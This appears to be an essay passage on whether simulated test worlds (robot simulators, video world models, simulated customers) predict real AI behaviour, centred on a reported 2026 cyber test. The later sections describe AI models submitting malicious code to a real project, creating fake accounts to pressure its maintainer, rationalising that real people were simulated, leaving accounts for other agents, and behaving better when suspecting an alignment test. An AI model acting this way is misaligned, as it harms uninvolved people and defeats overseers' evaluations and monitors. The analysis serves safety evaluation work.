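Later work found that added physics can do harm. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) compared policies trained in a simulator that modelled a four-legged robot's joints and contacts with policies trained in one that just moved the robot to wherever the policy told it to go. On a real Spot robot in an office lobby, the policy from the simple simulator completed all five test routes, while those from the detailed simulator completed between one and three. The detailed simulator was slower, so its policies got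 much less practice. It also modelled a different way of controlling the legs from the one built into Spot. Although the study compared simulators for training rather than for testing, it suggests that for both uses a physical detail helps if it affects the task and the simulator gets it right.

### Video models as test worlds

Some newer test worlds replace hand-written physics with a video model. The model takes the robot's current camera images and the movements its policy has just chosen, and generates the images that should come next. The policy then chooses new movements based on those images, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this kind of learned simulator a *world model*.

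Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot at a table. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checked the adapted model's predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The study compared eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Each trial in the video world started from a picture of the real scene and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

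The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. That error is tolerable when the goal is to choose a policy. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats the ranking as the useful result, because predicted and real success rates don't always match.

The researchers then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes physically to check the predictions. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most, followed by a new background and then soft toys. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

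This method is most useful for safety tests, because nobody has to put a hand in front of a robot. The researchers generated scenes containing a hazard and kept only those where a safe response depended on both the picture and the request. In one scene, the simulated robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

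This is valuable evidence that the simulator can find real hazards. But the team reports only examples in which the simulator had already shown harm, not how often it missed a hazard, so a simulator that missed nine out of ten could pass the same check.

Choromanski and colleagues report other weaknesses. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else, and contact with small objects was often unrealistic. Eight seconds is also too short for many accidents. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator should be independent enough of the system it tests. If a video model and a robot policy have learned from similar recordings, they may share blind spots.

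### Higher correlations, and failures that turn into successes

Later studies, published in 2026, report high correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in a video world and found a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a large public ranking based on real robots. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and a language model scored progress from 0 to 5, so a policy could get partial credit if the video went wrong halfway. The correlation improved with more trials, which suggests that variety of scenes matters a good deal.

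*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, using a model trained on failures as well as successes. That test was easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance. The policies never reacted to generated images, so errors in the video could not cause errors in their actions.

These figures measure how well a model predicts average success, but a model can get the average roughly right while misrepresenting the failures. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the video model showed a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data made up mostly of successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that the models it set out to improve also generated successful endings for failed grasps. This was most noticeable where a policy's success rate was low, so the models overestimated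 the worst policies most.

A useful model has to distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail, and making it more pessimistic isn't enough. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), extra training on failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that really succeeded.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on failures. The researchers ran five robot policies on 20 tasks in seven world models, and in a conventional simulator as the reference, to check whether each model reproduced the stage at which each policy tended to fail. The model with the best correlation for success rates, 0.597, had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stage of failure. Two runs of the reference simulator agreed at 0.942 and 0.903, so chance variation explains little of this result.

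They also looked for places where a small change to a scene made a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. A developer relying on them would think the policy was much less sensitive to small changes than it is.

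The correlations of 0.597 and 0.989 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that RoboWorld has solved the problem. Jeon and colleagues pooled each policy's results over many scenes, which evens out errors, while Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation within each task and averaged those. WorldFailBench also did not include RoboWorld or Veo, and its main reference was itself a simulator. In a smaller test on a real humanoid robot, the model that best matched the kinds of failure in sweeping had a negative correlation when the robot collected clothes. More encouragingly, *PlayWorld* (2026) compared the kinds of failure that its model predicted with those of real robots and found broad agreement and a correlation of 0.877 for success rates. Video models can therefore learn something about failure, but a high correlation for success rates doesn't establish that they have.

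### Language models in the role of customers

The same question applies to simulated people. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, looking up records and changing orders. Another language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state and, if the task requires it, whether the agent gave the necessary information.

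Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0 percent of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A gap of nearly nine points could easily determine which of two agents looks better if their developers used different customer models. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model plays a customer better, because newer models may have seen the tasks in their training data.

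The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, where a task's level was the share of five simulated attempts in which the agent had succeeded. To compare the results, they used a calibration error:

error = Σ w_i × | h_i − s_i |

Here h_i is the success rate with people at level i, s_i is the success rate with simulated customers, and w_i is the share of human attempts at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 points.

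Most of this does not show in the average success rate. The choice of tasks set the simulated average at 50 percent, and the agent's average with Americans was close, at 45.2 percent. But the agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0 percent on tasks where its simulated rate was 60 percent.

Part of the first difference probably arises because tasks picked for five failures out of five include some where the agent was unlucky. It will tend to do better on those tasks in any new test, even with the same simulated customer. That can't easily explain the second difference, because 39.0 percent is below the average for all the tasks. With three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could have a large effect.

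The errors also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The simulated customers used polite phrases in about twice as many of their turns as people did. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of those with simulated customers but only 24 percent of those with people. People more often misunderstood their instructions or followed them only in part, so studying only the simulated failures would mislead a developer about what to fix.

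A larger study with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, found that most simulated customers made the agent's work too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators, which volunteered information early and rarely showed impatience. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

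Zhou and colleagues also found that the program's score often didn't match people's judgments. When the program marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6 percent of the time. They judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A simulator that predicted the program's verdicts perfectly would therefore still be a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted.

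Neither study directly shows whether A will beat B, because each compared simulated and real customers mainly for a single agent. The participants were also only acting as customers, with no money or parcel of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues sensibly advise developers to compare all their agents with simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds.

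### Why a high correlation says little about rare disasters

Suppose robots P and Q both succeed at about 90 percent of their tasks, in simulation and in reality. P seriously injures someone once in 100,000 tasks and Q once in 1,000. Q is a hundred times more dangerous, but even if every injury counts as a failed task, their success rates differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A simulator that never showed an injury could have almost the same correlation between simulated and real success rates as one that reproduced every injury accurately.

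More ordinary trials would not help much. By the same calculation used for clean runs in many worlds, 1,600 real trials without an injury would only rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an injury rate above about 0.19 percent. At that rate, a robot doing 1,000 tasks a day would injure almost two people a day.

Differences in skill can also hide differences in conduct. If the agents in a study range from very poor to excellent, simulated scores will correlate highly with real ones as long as the very poor agents score low in both, but this correlation doesn't show whether the simulator can identify the more careful of two excellent agents. Skill and care may even conflict, as with the pursuit robots that caught more targets but collided slightly more often.

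Severe failures also tend to occur where simulators are weakest, with unusual objects, hard contact and events that are scarce in the training data. A world model that shows a robot lifting a carton it would really drop may make the same error with a knife. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) includes a policy's "risk profile" among the things a world model should preserve, but it uses the correlation of success rates as a key measure of agreement.

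*Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Scores on those questions therefore provide no direct evidence about these dangerous behaviours, even if they predict ordinary performance well.

### What a study of safety would have to measure

Such a study would record harm separately from success, as TanksWorld does, and measure how serious each harm is. It would compare agents that are about equally skilled but differ in how carefully they behave, so that skill alone couldn't explain the correlation between simulated and real scores. The researchers would have to fix the simulator's settings before the real tests, then run those tests with agents and in places they hadn't used to choose the settings.

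The most important addition would be to check the scenes that the simulator predicts will be safe. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 hazardous scenes and predicts harm in 50. Researchers rebuild all 50 with props, and the real robot causes harm in 40 of them. They then rebuild 100 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find harm in two. This suggests about 19 missed hazards among the 950, so the simulator caught 40 out of about 59, or 68 percent. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 67, which means the simulator might have caught as many as 95 percent of the hazards or as few as 37 percent. Narrowing that range would take many more real tests of scenes predicted to be safe, which would reduce the amount of testing the simulator saves.

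Researchers could reduce the cost by concentrating on pairs of similar scenes, as Zhang and colleagues did, but looking for harm instead of failure. They might move a hand gradually closer to the red block and compare the distances at which the simulated and real robots first touch the hand. They would also need to repeat the real test, since a robot may touch the hand on one attempt and miss it on the next, and this variation limits how well any simulator can predict a single attempt.

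This is possible with hands and laptops because props can stand in for them. For an agent that works online, the closest equivalent is a test account or a copy of a website, and a language model may recognise that these are fake.

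## A test that reached the real internet, and its simulated replays

One way to stop a language model from recognising fake websites is to give it real ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, used to do this routinely in its cyber tests because it wanted models to have the tools and freedom of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes tests from late July in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that mimic those of real organisations. In each run, the model had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid manipulating people.

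In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and wrongly concluded that a public software project was part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A member of the public examined the code and raised the alarm, the maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Altogether, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

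The test's design contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed to solve the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. An impossible task gives agents an incentive to break rules, but AISI points out that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

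iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes Mythos 5's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

### The same conduct without the internet

AISI and Anthropic each rebuilt the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's method. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers produced a summary of the work up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They corrected phrases that wrongly described real people as simulated, then let models resume the task from the summary for up to 50 turns. A program with no internet access made up a realistic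 result for each command the models ran.

The researchers then edited the summary to make the truth clearer, for example by adding that the maintainer was a real person whom the exercise did not cover. They made up to 16 edits and ran each model 225 times with varying numbers of edits. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed with all 16. When they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it usually stopped, but it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

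Mythos 5 gave much better answers when the researchers asked it about the situation. After about four edits, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models (Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued attacking in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, asking models what they think of an action is a poor substitute for testing them in a world where they can take it.

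Anthropic's replays seem at first to contradict AISI's, in which up to 16 edits made no difference. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5's rate fell to 13 percent when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that it could hurt real people.

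The likely explanation is timing, because AISI's summaries described an attack that was already under way. Anthropic got a similar result when it tested that situation. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and explains that the model inferred from its own progress notes that someone had already approved the plan. A short test with a clean start would miss this, so task length may matter more to this failure than how real the websites look.

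AISI's researchers also found that the longer an attack lasted, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. They had another model judge the evidence Mythos 5 had encountered. It judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in only one.

Many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were bad. It argued that responsible designers would never direct an attack at a stranger, so the person must be staged, which assumes that the designers had planned the attack. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, though the date was correct. In a few answers, it took the agreement between independent websites as a sign of an excellent simulation. More realistic detail can't persuade a model that reasons like this, because it treats each detail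 as evidence that the simulation is well made. Cannell wanted to keep agents ignorant of computers so that they would take a simulation for reality, and Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because every clearly invalid reason they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic likewise judged that the model had no aim beyond solving the challenge, though it called the fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own tests.

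### A hundred invented scenarios

AISI then tested whether the behavior was specific to one transcript. It generated 100 simulated cyber challenges, each starting after several failed attempts at a solution, and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, the main reason it gave when it did not, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

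| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
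| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles | under 10% |

Some of the low scores are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code here, but this was mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected them, and it often continued the attack in the replays of the July incident. It might have scored very differently in a world with fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more room.

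### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

A model's beliefs about the test can distort these scores. *Simulation awareness* means the model considers or believes that the world or services it deals with are simulated. *Evaluation awareness* means it considers or believes that somebody is testing it. A model can have either without the other. Mythos 5 knew in July that it was in a cyber exercise, but it may not have suspected that anyone was interested in its conduct.

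AISI looked for both in the models' written reasoning. In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, though all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real. Evaluation awareness varied much more. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which examines conduct rather than skill, in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the run, it recognised an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Anthropic's more recent models were much more aware that their alignment was being tested, both while working and when asked.

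As in Encultured's game, a model may behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation and better when it believes it is in an alignment test. Suppose two models would each attack an outsider in 20 percent of comparable real situations, and at the same rate in test runs they take to be real. The older model thinks the world is simulated in half of its test runs and attacks in 50 percent of those, so its measured rate is 35 percent. The newer model suspects an alignment test in 90 percent of its runs and never attacks in those, so its measured rate is 2 percent. The newer model looks far safer, although both would attack equally often in reality. The biases can also cancel out and give the right rate by accident.

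AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to explain the improvement in Anthropic's newer models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't separate better conduct from the large rise in evaluation awareness. Both could be causes, but AISI's caution is justified, because more runs of the same test would contain the same signs that it is a test. The earlier calculation for 300 clean worlds doesn't apply to Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs, because they were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios and the model may have recognised them as tests.

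To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how much the model suspects a test without changing the temptation. They could remove the details it cites as signs of an alignment test and see whether the attack rate rises. Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones would be weaker evidence, because an especially blatant temptation may cause both suspicion and restraint.

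Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real, because models sometimes say this about real situations. Mythos 5 called real people simulated in July, and OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of one model's internal work traffic, where the tasks were real. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate therefore matters even though the model usually stated, correctly, that the results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the attacks would have been outside Astra's instructions in any case. Their approach is sensible for deciding whether a model has a problem, but the 32 percent doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack in reality.

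### What the real event adds to the replays

Safety researchers can rarely compare a real event with simulated versions of it. Two of the models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appear in both the July test and the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its real runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. In the scenarios, their rates of attempted delivery were 60 and 7 percent. Mythos 5's rate was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's in the real test and about nine times in the scenarios.

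That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because a simulator that ranked the two models at random would get the order right half the time. The figures also aren't directly comparable, since the real ones include every kind of unsanctioned action. The attack on the maintainer seems to have occurred in only one of Mythos 5's 43 real runs, or about 2 percent, compared with 60 percent in the simulation. The gap doesn't prove that the simulation exaggerates, because every simulated scenario began after several failures, when the temptation is greatest.

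The replays do show that this conduct doesn't require real websites or real victims. A program that made up GitHub's replies elicited it hundreds of times, without risk to anyone. But the conduct was first discovered on the open internet. AISI had not anticipated that models would use their internet access against real people, and it wrote the 100 scenarios only after one had. As with the gridworlds, a simulated world is good for measuring a failure that somebody already knows about.

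In July, a Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse. Later agents found and used them, although nobody had designed a way for the runs to communicate. This surprise would have been hard to find in a simulator that resets after each run. Because what one agent left behind changed the world for the next, the 43 runs were not independent, and the 21 percent is less certain than it would be if they were.

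A single event can't show how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use, where the filters are on and most tasks don't involve attacking anything. It also can't show which part of the set-up caused the conduct, because the open internet, the missing filters, the difficult task and the faulty instructions were all present at once. The replays partly make up for this because researchers can change one condition at a time, but AISI's replays were all cyber challenges.

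The July incident looks less like a one-off because Anthropic found four others in its own records, all from cyber tests built by one partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's final check, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as severe. In July the testers did not falsely tell Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, so that can't be the only reason it called the maintainer simulated. Anthropic also thinks the underlying failures may not be specific to cyber tests, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That is plausible, because any long and frustrating task could produce momentum, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has shown it yet.

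### Who bears the cost of an open world

How dangerous a world is depends little on how rich it looks. Zhu and Cai observe that a generated landscape may look endless but run in a simulator that anyone can reset, while one short command may affect a live bank or hospital. The July agents worked mostly with text, but their world was far more open than the video worlds used to test robots.

Because the test ran on the real internet, it included things its designers could not have written. The maintainer had a real project to protect, a stranger chose to examine the code, and the agents could use the whole internet to find options nobody had thought of. But the maintainer had never agreed to take part and had to deal with a determined and dishonest opponent for AISI's benefit. Zhu and Cai argue that people in this position need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy, separate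 from those of whoever sent the agent. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users Mythos 5 had dealt with and remove what the agents had left behind, but only afterwards.

AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempts from succeeding. Its general security monitoring eventually detected the unusual traffic, and staff shut everything down within an hour, but by then the activity had gone on for up to three days. Anthropic says its own systems would have flagged the conduct immediately. That may well be true, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that an Anthropic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that assessed the actions without considering the model's justifications would be safer.

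Most of the danger in July came from the model's connection to outsiders. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In its October summary, AISI (2026) sets a stricter standard that a completely open world can't meet: test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Adding reality in steps

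The July test went from a simulated network to the entire internet in one step. Staged transfer would add real-world features gradually and measure the agent's behavior at each stage. Zhu and Cai support the general principle, arguing that developers should give an agent more freedom to act only where evidence shows that they can limit its authority, detect failures and recover from them. The July incident suggests what researchers might test for at particular stages.

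Researchers could start by adding noise to the simulation, such as irrelevant projects with suggestive names, tools that fail at random and out-of-date records. This takes little effort and endangers nobody. According to iTnews, Mythos 5 found its victims through coincidences, such as keywords that happened to match the exercise. A tidy simulation has few coincidences because its designers included almost everything for a purpose, so an agent that treats every detail as a clue may do well in it. If attacks on bystanders became more common after the noise was added, researchers would know that the agent acts on weak evidence, which is a fault whatever its goals are.

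Other agents would come next. If a simulated maintainer refused the code, testers could see whether the agent accepts the refusal or starts to deceive. If the world persisted between runs, they could see whether agents leave help for one another. Simulated maintainers may be too accommodating, though, since the customer-service studies suggest that simulated people tend to be more polite and helpful than real ones. Volunteers could play some of the maintainers on a project that the testers own. Their answers would be more realistic, but they would expect trouble, so they might catch an attack that a busy programmer would miss.

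Delayed effects would test whether an agent that has started a plan continues despite evidence that its target is real. Researchers could give the agent the same evidence before it has done anything, an hour into its plan, and a day into it, then see when the evidence stops changing its behavior. Anthropic's figures suggest that this point can come early. Delays could also reveal an agent that behaves well only when the results of its actions are quickly visible. For instance, a victim's complaint could arrive long after the agent has received credit for finishing.

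The last stage before full access is limited contact with the real internet. Agents might first read approved sites without changing them, and later write to accounts that the testers control. Messages to anyone else could be held in a queue for a person to check. In July, such a queue would have recorded the attempts to reach the maintainer without delivering them. But the testers would also have learned less, because some of the worst conduct came after the maintainer and others had objected, and they could not have objected to messages they never received. Someone would have to simulate their replies, which brings back the problem of simulated people.

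By changing one feature at a time, researchers could identify which one altered the agent's behavior, something they could not do with the July test. They would also need to measure at every stage whether the agent suspected a test. If attacks increased when the agent gained limited real access, the cause might be the new opportunities or a loss of suspicion.

This also makes it risky to move a model to the next stage because it behaved well in the previous one. The early stages are the most artificial, so a model with high evaluation awareness may pass them easily and show its ordinary behaviour only when it can affect outsiders. The limits on each stage therefore have to stay in place even if the earlier results were perfect.

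The company that built the model can add a further stage by deploying it internally, where it does real work under closer supervision than customers would accept. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting an earlier Mythos model work more widely as an agent within the company. A review of that length can catch conduct that appears quickly, but it might miss a failure that builds up over a long task.
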